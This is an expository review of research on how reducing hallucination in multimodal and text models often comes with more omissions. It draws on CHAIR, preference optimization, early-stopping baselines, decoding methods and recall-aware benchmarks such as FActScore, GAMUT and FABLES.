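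### Training on CHAIR alone

Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of outputs to favour the preferred one. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* presents a version called CHAIR-DPO, which chooses the preferred output using CHAIRi, the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and an object detector lists the objects in the image. The answer with the lower CHAIRi becomes the preferred one, and ties are discarded.

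CHAIRi does not measure omissions, so this ranking does not penalize them. An answer that names two objects in the image ranks above an answer that names nine and adds an object that is not there.

The paper compares CHAIR-DPO with other ways of training LLaVA-1.5-7B on AMBER, where Cover is the share of annotated objects that a description mentions:

| Training method | CHAIR | Cover |
|---|---|---|
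| None | 7.6 | 51.7 |
| HA-DPO | 6.7 | 49.8 |
| HALVA | 6.6 | 53.0 |
| mDPO | 4.4 | 52.4 |
| MFPO | 4.1 | 55.7 |
| REVERSE | 4.0 | 26.9 |
| CHAIR-DPO, strongest setting | 3.0 | 46.6 |

A setting in CHAIR-DPO controls how much the trained model may differ from the original. Loosening it lowered the hallucination score, CHAIR, from 3.8 to 3.0, but also lowered Cover, which measures how many of the annotated objects are mentioned, from 48.7 to 46.6. REVERSE lost far more coverage, and its descriptions leave out nearly three quarters of the annotated objects.

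However, preference optimization does not always reduce coverage. mDPO and MFPO lowered CHAIR and slightly raised Cover. Both methods include a training objective meant to keep the model's answers tied to the image.

### Four preference-optimized models

*Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) tested four public versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B that other researchers had trained by preference optimization. They differ mainly in where the preferences come from. RLAIF-V uses feedback from open models, and CHAIR-DPO uses CHAIRi scores. CSR uses the model's own ratings, adjusted by a separate model that scores how well a text matches an image. HA-DPO trains the model to reject answers with planted hallucinations.

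Each model described 500 COCO images in detail. The F1 scores in the table count each object class once per caption, because more than half of all mentions repeat a class the caption has already named.

| Model | CHAIRi | Recall | F1 | Object classes per caption | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (base) | 14.4% | 80.5% | 76.9% | 3.2 | 89.7 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 78.7% | 2.2 | 93.4 |
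| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 76.5% | 2.1 | 77.6 |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 75.7% | 2.2 | 75.1 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 77.3% | 2.8 | 83.5 |

All four versions hallucinated less than the base model and left out more. RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR each named about one fewer object class per caption. None of the four had a significantly higher F1 than the base model. RLAIF-V came closest, with a gain of 1.8 points and a 95% interval from −0.01 to 4.0. On a second set of 500 COCO images, CSR's F1 was 2.0 points lower than the base model's, a significant difference.

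F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, so it can't determine which model is better. Someone who minds a false object more than a missing one could reasonably prefer RLAIF-V to the base model. Lee's main test compares hallucination rates at the same recall, so it doesn't require a choice of weights.

### Stopping the base model early

The test makes the base model name fewer objects, without any training, and measures how far its hallucination rate falls. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and in Lee's tests it always chose the token with the highest score. The model ends its answer by producing a special end-of-text token. Adding a constant, called a bias, to that token's score makes the model stop sooner.

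1. The base model writes its normal caption. At every step, a program records the score of the end-of-text token and the highest score of any other token.
2. For a given bias, the program cuts the caption at the first step where the end-of-text score plus the bias is at least as high as the best other score. The text before the cut stays the same, because the bias changes only one token's score. One run of the model therefore supplies the captions for every positive bias.
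3. The program computes recall and CHAIRi for each bias. A larger bias gives shorter captions and lower recall.
4. Lee picks the bias at which the base model's recall matches that of the preference-optimized model and compares their CHAIRi.

Lee chose the bias on half of the images and made the comparison on the other half, to avoid fitting the bias to chance features of the images. Lee did this for five random splits, using each half in turn to choose the bias.

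The result is a "stopping share", the part of the improvement that early stopping reproduces:

- stopping share = (base CHAIRi − CHAIRi of the base model stopped early) ÷ (base CHAIRi − CHAIRi of the preference-optimized model)

RLAIF-V lowers the base model's CHAIRi from 14.4% to 3.4%, a reduction of 11.0 points. When the base model is stopped early enough to match RLAIF-V's recall, its CHAIRi falls to about 7.7%, which is 6.7 points below its normal rate. Stopping early therefore reproduces about 61% of RLAIF-V's reduction (6.7 ÷ 11.0).

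| Model | CHAIRi | CHAIRi of base at equal recall | Stopping share, first image set | Stopping share, second image set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 7.7% | 61% | 58% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 6.3% | 77% | 61% |
| CSR | 5.5% | 6.8% | 86% | 74% |

Early stopping therefore reproduces 58% to 86% of the CHAIRi gain of these three models. It works because hallucinated objects appear more in the later parts of a description, as Wang and colleagues found when they built AMBER. HA-DPO's gain was only 2.3 points on the first set, and Lee detected no advantage over the base model at equal recall on either set.

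At equal recall, the three models in the table keep an advantage of 4.3 to 5.0 points for RLAIF-V, 2.4 to 4.6 for CHAIR-DPO and 1.3 to 2.5 for CSR across the two sets, although CSR's advantage on the first set was barely distinguishable from zero. On AMBER, RLAIF-V's stopping share is 20%, because its Cover fell by just 1.8 points and there was little for early stopping to reproduce. CSR's share on AMBER is 103%, so early stopping accounts for its whole gain there.

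The stopping share does not show that training worked by teaching the models to stop. The base model could also have become more cautious in other ways. Lee tried asking the base model for a brief description and cutting captions after a fixed number of sentences. The best result from any of these approaches gave similar shares on the first set: 59%, 77% and 90%.

### Why equal length is the wrong comparison

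Researchers usually correct for brevity by comparing captions of equal length. With the same early-stopping method but matched word counts, the base model reproduced only 0% to 24% of the four models' gains on the first set.

RLAIF-V's captions average 93 words and the base model's 90, so matching for length leaves the base captions unchanged and reproduces none of the gain. Yet RLAIF-V names 2.2 object classes per caption and the base model 3.2. Lee had to cut the base model's captions to about 52 words on average to bring them down to the same recall. Preference optimization had trained RLAIF-V to write as much about fewer things, which word counts don't measure.

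Word counts can also mislead in the opposite direction, because a much shorter caption may mention almost as many objects. In *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, the 2-billion-parameter model trained on curated data wrote captions 59% shorter than the one trained on uncurated data, with almost the same object recall.

### Objects that longer captions do not bring back

Lee tested whether preference optimization makes models leave out objects only because it makes them stop too soon. Subtracting up to 10 from the end-of-text score makes a model continue past its usual end, which would restore the missing objects if early stopping were the only cause.

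Recall barely improved as the captions grew longer. CHAIR-DPO's captions went from 78 to 117 words but recovered only 9% of the recall it had lost relative to the base model. RLAIF-V recovered 2% and CSR 4%. Each figure is the best result obtained while fewer than 5% of captions reached the 512-token limit. In the added text, 94% to 96% of object mentions repeated a class that the caption had already named. For example, RLAIF-V added a closing sentence about a bride and groom enjoying their cake to a caption that had already mentioned the people and the cake.

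HA-DPO behaved differently and recovered 58% of its lost recall, but it had lost only 4.5 points to begin with.

The base model's captions for the same images name 47% to 48% of the object classes that RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR miss, so many of these omissions appeared only after training. The base model also guesses, so naming an object doesn't prove that it recognised the object.

### Evidence of better use of the image

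Lee also checked whether the trained models had become better at separating real from hallucinated objects. He took the base model's captions, which contain 3,177 mentions of real objects and 534 of hallucinated ones, and measured how much each trained model had changed the probability of each mention. He then repeated the measurement with the wrong image.

RLAIF-V lowered the average log-probability of real objects by 2.7 and that of hallucinated objects by 6.9, a gap of 4.2. With the wrong image, the gap shrank to 0.85. The model became less likely to mention real objects and much less likely to mention hallucinated ones, and it relied on the correct image to distinguish them. This fits with RLAIF-V's larger advantage at equal recall.

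For CHAIR-DPO, the gap was 0.52 with both the right image and the wrong one. The model had apparently learned to avoid words that are often hallucinated, whatever the image shows. The gaps for CSR and HA-DPO were also small, and no larger with the right image.

RLAIF-V did less well on the yes-or-no questions of POPE. In the random version, it answered "yes" to 33.5% of the questions, compared with 40.6% for the base model, although "yes" is correct for half of them. Its accuracy was 82.8%, down from the base model's 88.4%. Lee then added a constant to the base model's score for "yes" so that it gave that answer equally rarely. With this change, the base model came within 0.8 points of the accuracy of each of the four trained models on every version of POPE. RLAIF-V's better discrimination in captions thus did not carry over to direct questions about objects.

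### Adding the missing objects back

Since the base captions contain many of the lost objects, Lee tried combining them with the preference-optimized captions. For each object class that appears only in the base caption, the method looks up the base model's confidence when it generated the word. If the confidence exceeds a threshold, the method appends a sentence such as "There is also a handbag in the image." to the preference-optimized caption. This requires a second caption for every image but no further training.

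Lee set the thresholds on the first image set so that recall would reach the base level and then applied them unchanged to the second:

| Model | Recall, before → after | Distinct objects that are hallucinated, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 66.4% → 79.2% | 8.4% → 21.6% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 64.6% → 79.5% | 7.6% → 25.0% |
| CSR | 64.7% → 79.7% | 12.2% → 25.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (base) | 80.1% | 26.9% |

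The method recovered nearly all the lost recall but undid most of the reduction in hallucination. Only 41% to 45% of the objects it added were in the image. In one failure, the base model had hallucinated a parking lot, and the method added a truck that was in the image along with a car and a fire hydrant that were not.

Stopping the base model slightly early would have done about as well as CHAIR-DPO or CSR. Only RLAIF-V with restored objects was clearly better than the base model at the same recall.

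Restoring about half of the lost recall works better. RLAIF-V then reached a recall of 72.3% with 12.1% of its distinct objects hallucinated, compared with 17.5% for the base model stopped early at the same recall. CHAIR-DPO had a similar advantage, but CSR's was too small to be statistically significant. A higher threshold lets in fewer guesses, but the method never checks the added objects against the image. Adding that check would be the obvious next step.

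### Methods applied while the model writes

Some methods change how a trained model chooses words without retraining it. Fazli and colleagues tested six of them on three 7-billion-parameter models. VCD and M3ID compare the model's predictions with those it makes when the image is distorted or given less weight, and favour words that depend on the image. AGLA and CAAC adjust the model's attention to parts of the image. CEI and AFTER alter the model's internal activations as it generates text.

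The table gives CHAIRs, the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object, followed by object recall, both in percent.

| Method | LLaVA-NeXT | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0 / 64.7 | 46.6 / 79.6 | 50.8 / 75.7 |
| VCD | 42.6 / 69.9 | 53.8 / 80.0 | 59.2 / 74.8 |
| M3ID | 40.8 / 65.2 | 56.2 / 82.2 | 69.8 / 74.0 |
| AGLA | 29.6 / 59.4 | 55.2 / 78.2 | 51.0 / 72.4 |
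| CAAC | 30.0 / 64.8 | 38.2 / 74.4 | 38.6 / 72.8 |
| CEI | 30.6 / 64.5 | 31.0 / 68.6 | 30.4 / 69.2 |
| AFTER | 25.8 / 62.9 | 39.6 / 76.5 | 30.6 / 69.4 |

CAAC and CEI lowered CHAIRs by 2 to 3 points on LLaVA-NeXT with almost no change in recall. On LLaVA-1.5, they lowered CHAIRs by more but lost 5 and 11 points of recall. Some of the researchers who ran this comparison also developed both methods, so they had no obvious reason to understate the results. Every reduction in CHAIRs of more than 3 points in the table came with a loss of 1.8 to 11 points of recall.

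For LLaVA-NeXT, Fazli and colleagues report a correlation of 0.73 between CHAIRs and recall, and of 0.70 between AMBER's hallucination rate and Cover. Each correlation is based on only seven points, one for the unmodified model and one for each of the six methods. Without VCD, which has the highest recall and CHAIRs, the correlation on CHAIR drops to about 0.47. The full table is better evidence than either correlation, and it contains exceptions. On AMBER, AFTER lowered LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate from 31.3% to 30.3% while raising Cover from 48.7% to 51.4%.

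AFTER is another case where response length is misleading. On LLaVA-NeXT, it increased the average response from 173 to 216 tokens but lowered recall.

To test whether the methods improved vision more generally, Fazli and colleagues used MMStar, a set of multiple-choice questions designed to be unanswerable without the image. No method raised average accuracy for more than one of the three models. On questions about fine detail, only 2 of the 18 combinations of method and model gained more than one point. Each question type has only 250 examples, so a one-point change is two or three answers, too few to mean much. Still, a method that improved vision should have produced more gains than this.

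These results are consistent with risk suppression but do not show how much of the improvement it explains, because Fazli and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal recall. CEI cut InstructBLIP's CHAIRs by 20 points and its recall by 6.5. Without a stopping curve for InstructBLIP, we cannot tell whether CEI did better than stopping early would have.

### Methods that keep recall

In *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that early stopping explains part of the success of VTI, an existing method that adds a fixed adjustment to a model's internal values while it writes. At each step, they measured how far the end-of-text token's score was below the highest score of any other token. VTI narrowed that gap, so LLaVA-1.5 finished sooner. Its average caption length fell from 98.7 to 80.3, and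 its recall fell from 77.7% to 75.1%.

The paper's own method, MESA, is meant to reduce hallucination while changing little else. It trains a small network to disturb the image data so that the model behaves as if the image were blurred, masked or missing. A second training objective keeps most of the model's other word predictions unchanged. The difference between the model's normal and disturbed internal values gives the direction of hallucination, and MESA steers the model the opposite way.

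On 1,000 COCO images, MESA lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIRs from 48.8% to 31.0% and its recall from 77.7% to 75.8%. For Qwen-VL, CHAIRs fell from 38.7% to 29.0% while recall stayed at 72.7% and captions became slightly longer, so naming fewer real objects cannot explain that improvement.

With LLaVA-1.5, MESA lowered CHAIRi by 4.8 points but also lost 1.9 points of recall. In Lee's tests, stopping the same model early enough to lose 1.5 points of recall lowered CHAIRi by 1.2 points. At that rate, the lost recall would account for about a third of MESA's drop in CHAIRi, though this estimate is rough because the two studies used different images.

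MESA's results also depend on its settings. When LLaVA-1.5 chose words with some randomness instead of always taking the most likely one, recall fell by 0.9 to 4.2 points. Zhang and colleagues set the strength of the adjustment to 1.4 for these tests and report that recall drops markedly at 1.6.

Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, let the user choose the balance between precision and recall. The model proposes up to 30 versions of its next sentence. One program rates how free of hallucination the caption would be with each version, and another estimates object recall with the help of an object detector. The method keeps the version with the highest combined score and repeats the process for the next sentence:

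- score = w × hallucination rating + (1 − w) × recall estimate

The hallucination rating is higher for captions that the program judges to contain fewer hallucinations. With w = 1 only this rating counts, and with w = 0 only recall does. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5:

| Setting | CHAIRi on COCO | Recall on COCO | CHAIR on AMBER | Cover on AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal writing | 15.1% | 81.3% | 7.6% | 49.3% |
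| w = 1 | 4.5% | 76.0% | 3.4% | 52.4% |
| w = 0.5 | 5.3% | 78.6% | 4.4% | 60.8% |
| w = 0.25 | 7.7% | 81.6% | 6.5% | 63.8% |
| w = 0 | 24.2% | 85.2% | 14.8% | 64.3% |

At w = 0.25, the method roughly halved CHAIRi on COCO with no loss of recall. On AMBER, even w = 1 raised Cover. These results are the strongest evidence here that a model can hallucinate less without naming fewer objects. The table also shows that pursuing either goal alone has a drawback. For example, w = 0 gives the highest recall but more hallucination than normal writing.

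The captions improve because the two rating programs use other vision models to pick the best sentences, while the captioning model still generates the same kinds of sentences. This makes no difference to someone who only needs a better caption, but it does not show that LLaVA-1.5 itself identifies what is in an image more accurately. Using 30 versions of each sentence also raised the average time per caption from 1.4 to 14.8 seconds.

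The evidence from DatologyAI's curated data is weaker. The curated 2-billion-parameter model made 19% fewer hallucinated mentions per caption than the uncurated one. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* reports that the two models' grounding was similar per character of text, and so attributes the drop to brevity rather than better grounding. The published averages fit this explanation poorly. If captions shrank by 59% and hallucinated mentions by only 19%, hallucinated mentions per character would have roughly doubled. The recall result is more useful because it shows that a model can learn to be concise without naming fewer objects.

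### Models and images tested

Most of this evidence comes from models with about 7 billion parameters, and Lee's comes from a single base model released in 2023. The images come mostly from COCO and AMBER. Recall in these tests covers only objects, so a model could keep its recall and still stop mentioning that a valve is open or that there are three people instead of one.

None of these studies tested the leading commercial models of 2026. Lee's comparison needs the model's token scores and a version from before preference optimization, and developers of commercial models rarely provide both. Larger models may lose less recall, or their developers may already train them to cover more, but results from LLaVA-1.5 can't show whether either is true.

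Llama-3.2-Vision, the largest model in these studies at 11 billion parameters, had gone through preference optimization before Mañas and colleagues tested it. On COCO, its CHAIRi was 5.8% and its recall 71.5%, compared with 15.1% and 81.3% for LLaVA-1.5. Mañas and colleagues suggest that preference and safety training may have made Llama-3.2-Vision more conservative. The pattern resembles Lee's, and both models wrote about 90 words per caption. But the models differ in much more than preference training, and their prompts also differed. LLaVA-1.5 had to describe each image "in detail" and Llama-3.2-Vision "in a few sentences". Reward-guided decoding at w = 0.5 lowered Llama-3.2-Vision's CHAIRi to 4.8% without changing its recall.

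## Coverage of facts in summaries and long answers

People can list the objects in a photograph, but there is no ready-made list of the facts that a summary of a long document or an answer to an open question should contain. Early summary scores measured recall against summaries written by people. Most researchers switched to precision when they found that neural systems invented content. Newer recall measures, most of them from 2024 or later, take their lists of facts from search results, sports data and rubrics that people have checked. In most of these tests, models omit more facts than they get wrong, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the list used.

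### ROUGE and the Pyramid method

ROUGE, which dates from 2003, compares a system's summary with one that a person wrote. The R stands for "recall-oriented". The simplest version counts single words:

- ROUGE-1 recall = words of the human summary that also appear in the system's summary ÷ all words in the human summary

Suppose the human summary is "The patient is allergic to penicillin" and the system writes "The patient is allergic to latex". Five of the six words match, so recall is 0.83, although the system has left out the real allergy and added a false one.

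The Pyramid method, which Nenkova and Passonneau published in 2004, counts pieces of information, called "content units", instead of words. Several people summarise the same text, and annotators mark the content units in each summary. A unit's weight is the number of summaries that contain it.

- Pyramid score = total weight of the units in the system's summary ÷ highest total weight possible with the same number of units

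In an invented example, four people summarise a report about a factory fire. All four write that the fire destroyed the factory, three that nobody died, two that the fire began in a dryer and one that the smoke contained asbestos. Each unit's weight is the number of people who included it, so the weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1. A system's score is the total weight of the units it states, divided by the highest total possible for that number of units. A system that states only the first two units scores (4 + 3) ÷ (4 + 3) = 1.0, and one that states only the last two units scores (2 + 1) ÷ (4 + 3) = 0.43. The first system loses no points for omitting the other two units.

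Neither score can distinguish an invented statement from a true one that the human summarisers left out, because neither statement matches anything in the human summaries.

### The switch to precision

In a study by Maynez and colleagues, annotators found hallucinations in more than 70% of one-sentence news summaries. One summary gave Zac Goldsmith's first name as "Nigel" and wrongly described him as mayor of London, yet its ROUGE-1 F1 score was 45.7, higher than the 38.4 average of the study's best system. The researchers conclude that ROUGE indicates how informative a summary is but is not enough to judge its overall quality.

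The annotators had strict instructions to assess only hallucinations. This kept other aspects of quality from affecting the labels, but it also means the labels contain no information about omissions.

Many later metrics also cannot detect omissions. *FEQA* (2020) turns the statements in a summary into questions, answers them from the article and compares the answers with the summary. It can catch a false name or date, but it generates no questions about facts that the summary leaves out.

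### FActScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, extended this kind of checking to long answers. They asked models for biographies of 183 people and scored them as follows:

1. A language model splits the biography into atomic facts, and annotators correct the result.
2. Other annotators look up each fact in the English Wikipedia and decide whether Wikipedia supports it.
3. The score of a biography is the number of supported facts divided by the number of all facts.
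4. The score of a model is the average over the biographies it wrote. Requests that the model declined do not count.

Splitting the text into individual facts matters because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Overall, 58.3% of ChatGPT's facts were supported, with a range from 80% for well-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

FActScore measures only precision, and Min and colleagues left recall to future work. A model can therefore raise its score by answering less often. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the requests for biographies, and counting those as zero would lower its score from 58.3% to 50.0%. A longer answer with more supported facts also scores no higher if its precision is the same. The 7-billion-parameter versions of two early open models, Alpaca and Vicuna, both scored about 40%, but Alpaca's biographies contained 17 facts on average and Vicuna's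 contained 46. This works out to about 7 supported facts per biography for Alpaca and 18 for Vicuna.

The score also gives every fact the same weight. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that explains how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it and became queen. Its precision is high despite omitting the central event of her life. They recommend reporting the abstention rate and the average number of facts alongside the score, which would reveal the first two problems but not the omission of an important fact.

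Asking for longer answers can also introduce more errors. Precision was lower in the later parts of the biographies, and Min and colleagues suggested two likely causes: the facts that usually come first, such as nationality, appear more often in training data, and early errors lead to later ones. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested several explanations in controlled experiments in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. They found that precision falls mainly because the model runs out of facts it can recall reliably, and less because earlier errors build up.

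### Counting facts up to K

LongFact, whose 2,280 prompts date from 2024, came with a score called F1@K. It keeps FActScore's kind of precision and adds a recall term:

- recall at K = supported facts in the answer ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1
- F1@K = the harmonic mean of precision and recall at K

K is the number of supported facts that a complete answer should have. If K is 20, an answer with only four facts, all supported, has a precision of 1.0 but a recall of 0.2, so its F1 is 0.33. Including recall removes the advantage of very short answers.

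However, any K supported facts are enough for full recall. By a rough count, the biography of Mary I contains 15 atomic facts. If Wikipedia supported all of them and K were 10, recall would be 1.0 despite the missing event. Dejl and colleagues object that K is hard to choose and that the score doesn't identify what is missing. Jafari and colleagues add that K is usually the median number of claims that a group of models makes, so the standard for completeness depends on the models being tested.

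These limits also affect training research. *FactAlign* (2024), a method for making models more factual, uses two measures, FActScore's precision and LongFact's F1. A model could improve on both and still leave out the same important facts.

### Reference facts from retrieved documents

Jafari and colleagues instead compile a list of particular facts for each question:

1. A search retrieves documents about the question, from Wikipedia for biographies and from Google for LongFact.
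2. A language model extracts short, independent facts from each passage.
3. A program groups near-duplicates and keeps one fact from each group.
4. An LLM judge rates the relevance and salience of each fact. The facts are then in order of importance, and the evaluator can cut off the list at any point.
5. A judge decides whether the answer covers each remaining fact. It has to assume that the fact is true and count it as covered only if a reader who had nothing but the answer would be confident of it.

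According to the paper's abstract, models do much better on precision than on recall. This holds for all six models on biographies and on LongForm, a varied set of writing prompts, but on LongFact three of the six have higher recall than precision.

The absolute numbers are probably too low. No model had a precision above 14.1% or a recall above 10.9% on biographies. Human annotators, also using Wikipedia, had found 58% of ChatGPT's facts about the same 183 people to be supported. The models in the two evaluations differ, but a gap this large suggests that the retrieved passages contained too little information. The extraction prompt may lower recall further, since it specifies "something unusual about the topic" and excludes general statements. An ordinary biography would omit many unusual facts without being a bad answer.

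These problems affect the comparison between more and less prominent facts less, because the same procedure is used for both. Jafari and colleagues measured recall for the single most important fact, for the top five and for the whole list. Models covered a few important facts fairly well but were less reliable on the full list. Salience better predicted the one fact a model would mention, while relevance mattered more as the list grew. The two ratings overlap, though. The paper describes salience as how central a fact is to the topic, but the judge's prompt defines it as importance for answering the question.

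Models also often give one correct answer and leave out the others. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests models on 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which sources diverge, so a complete response needs more than one verified answer. The largest version of Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion parameters, gave no verified answer to 8.5% of the questions and gave all the verified answers to only 32.3%. The best open model, which has over a trillion parameters, gave all of them for 52.4%. Letting a model reason before answering did not always help. In two cases the paper describes, the model treated one account as the consensus while reasoning and dropped the other.

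### Automatic detection of missing facts

Dejl and colleagues compare three ways of finding what an answer leaves out of a set of background texts:

- The entailment method compares atomic facts from the answer and the texts, pair by pair. A fact from the texts counts as missing if nothing in the answer entails it.
- The question-answer method generates questions about the content of the answer and the texts. A language model answers each question once from the answer and once from each text, and then compares the results.
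- The end-to-end method gives a language model the question, the texts and the answer together and asks it to list the covered and missing facts.

The entailment method requires the most computation. With 20 facts in the answer and 60 in the texts, it needs 2 × 20 × 60 + 60 × 59 = 5,940 comparisons. But it can produce the shortest list of facts that would make the answer complete, because adding a specific fact also covers the general ones that follow from it.

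Testing these methods requires answers with known gaps. Dejl and colleagues used two collections of texts that contradict each other, with answers based on a known part of the texts. An answer that gives only one side of a contradiction should score as incomplete. They tried each method with five open models. They also checked 50 outputs per method by hand, using the best model for each:

| Method | Outputs with no errors |
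|---|---|
| Entailment | 48% |
| Question-answer | 66% |
| End-to-end | 88% |

The simplest method did best in the manual check. It also had the highest average score in the automatic test, where it agreed with the known gaps 85% of the time, compared with 81% for the question-answer method. The entailment method did worst, probably because it compares facts without their context.

A weakness of the end-to-end method is that its quality depends more on the model that runs it. On the collection with longer texts, the question-answer method was significantly better with three of the five models. A manual review of one of these three found that the end-to-end method sometimes failed to match facts when the text and the answer worded them differently. Both test collections consist of contradictions, so the results may not carry over to more ordinary omissions. LLM judges also have particular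 trouble with omissions in other settings.

The coverage score also depends on the method used. Dejl and colleagues took 500 questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, supplied three web texts for each and told the models to answer comprehensively. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, covered 83% of the facts by the end-to-end method but 71% by the question-answer method, which lists more facts, each of them smaller. Scores from one method can be used to rank models, but a coverage percentage means little unless the method is also reported. The methods also treat every supplied text as reliable, so a model that sensibly ignores a false claim loses points for omitting it.

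### A complete list from racing data

A recall score that uses retrieved documents is only an estimate, because the documents may lack important facts. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) uses Formula 1 racing because a program can list all the relevant facts. The timing data record when each car stopped for new tyres, which tyres it used and how far apart the cars were. Fixed rules turn these data into a list of facts for each decision. For an undercut, in which a driver stops before a rival to get ahead, the list contains both drivers' pit laps, the move and its outcome, and the time gained.

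Six models received the data and explained the decisions. A language model extracted the claims from each explanation, and a program compared them with the list.

| Model | English: precision / recall | Portuguese: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.7% / 73.0% | 81.5% / 84.4% |
| grok-4.3 | 87.8% / 83.8% | 88.7% / 46.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.1% / 52.8% | 88.6% / 51.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4% / 46.9% | 85.5% / 48.3% |
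| GPT-5.4 mini | 82.0% / 42.0% | 85.0% / 49.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.8% / 76.3% | 85.5% / 49.5% |

The abstract calls grok-4.3 the most precise model, which is true only in Portuguese. There it leads GPT-5.5 in precision by 0.1 points, but it covers only 46% of the relevant facts and comes last on F1. In English the most precise model is Claude Sonnet 4.6, which covers 73% of the facts and comes second on F1. The English order is uncertain, because the paper gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a precision of 82.4% in one comparison and 90.1% in another.

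The more robust result is that a model's precision is a poor predictor of its recall. In English, the models differ by at most 8 points on precision but by up to 42 points on recall. Santillana repeated the test with weather forecasts, where each record contains only a few facts, such as temperature and wind. On the forecasts, grok-4.3 was the most precise model in all three languages, including Spanish, but covered between 48% and 51% of the facts in each language.

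An obvious explanation is that the prompt asked only for an explanation and not for every fact. Santillana therefore wrote a second prompt that asked for every fact the data could support and named the kinds of fact to include. Five models answered it in English:

| Model | Recall, neutral prompt | Recall, thorough prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 42% | 52% |
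| GPT-5.5 | 53% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 76% | 57% |
| grok-4.3 | 84% | 27% |

Average recall fell from 60% to 47% in this test when models were asked for completeness. Grok-4.3 dropped two thirds of the facts it had been stating, and it is hard to see why a request for every fact would cause that. Santillana reports that failed calls to the extraction model were at one point counted as zero coverage, which reversed a ranking until he corrected it by rescoring. A drop this large needs an independent repeat before anyone concludes that asking for completeness lowers recall.

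Training was more effective than prompting. A model with 1 billion parameters reached a recall of 97% and a precision of 99% after training on example explanations. Those examples were templates that state the listed facts, so the result shows that a small model can learn what to include when the list is always the same, but not that it would explain an unfamiliar situation well.

The list contains everything the rules can derive from the timing data, but it may omit things a racing fan would want to know. No human judge checked the scores.

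### GAMUT

For many questions, a fixed list of required facts is the wrong standard. If someone asks which dishes use a certain ingredient, two good answers may have no dish in common. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) presents GAMUT, a benchmark designed with this in mind. It has 1,813 questions that a wearer of smart glasses might ask about something in view, such as what a dish is and how to prepare it.

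Each question comes with a rubric of about 15 checks. Some checks cover compulsory facts. For an open list, one check may require the answer to "mention at least 2 of the following", with further checks crediting each additional item. For a process, a check covers the order of the steps. Every check belongs to one of three weighted tiers: content that a correct answer must contain (0.6), content that improves the answer (0.3), and background (0.1).

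An LLM judge decides whether the answer meets, partly meets, misses or contradicts each check. Within each tier, the score is:

- tier score = (met + ½ × partly met − 2 × contradicted) ÷ (met + partly met + missing + 2 × contradicted)

An answer that meets four of six checks and misses two scores 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67. If it contradicts one of those two instead of missing it, it scores (4 − 2) ÷ (4 + 1 + 2) = 0.29. An answer that meets three checks and misses three scores 0.5, so it ranks above an answer with four correct points and one false one. Chen and colleagues chose this penalty so that cautious answers would score higher than confidently wrong ones. An evaluator more concerned about omissions would choose a smaller penalty.

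These are the results for 7 of the 14 models, with scores on the original questions and on a version that names the object in words:

| Model | Score | Checks missed | Checks contradicted | Score, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7 | 29.2% | 4.1% | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1 | 38.6% | 2.6% | 59.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5 | 32.6% | 5.2% | 62.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6 | 42.0% | 4.5% | 58.5 |
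| GPT-4o | 34.2 | 54.3% | 3.4% | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 33.0 | 39.8% | 8.7% | 47.2 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 5.1 | 68.3% | 8.3% | 17.7 |

Claude Opus 4.8 contradicts half as many checks as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and scores higher even though it misses more checks. This pattern is much like that of the image models whose hallucination rates fell as they named fewer objects. On the text-only questions, however, Opus 4.6 scores higher.

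Chen and colleagues conclude that the main failure is omission rather than error, since even the best model misses about seven checks for every one it contradicts. The rubric exaggerates this difference because it can count every omission of an expected fact, but counts a false statement only if the statement contradicts a check. A model could invent a dish that is not on the list without lowering its score.

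Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks first, but it also drafted the questions and rubrics and served as the main judge. Rescoring all the answers with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge produced the same ranking, so biased judging probably doesn't explain Gemini's lead. The rubrics could still give Gemini an advantage. Human annotators revised them over two rounds, but they may still favour facts that Gemini tends to mention.

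### Omissions in book summaries

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, avoided the need for a list by hiring 14 people who had already read recent novels for pleasure. These readers were given summaries of those books by five models, judged every claim in each summary, and then commented freely on the whole. The 26 books came out in 2023 or 2024, so the models were unlikely to have seen existing summaries of them.

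| Model | Claims per summary | Faithful claims | Summaries criticised for omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 22.9 | 90.9% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4 | 26.2 | 78.2% | 65.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 21.7 | 77.6% | 80.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23.2 | 71.5% | 84.6% |
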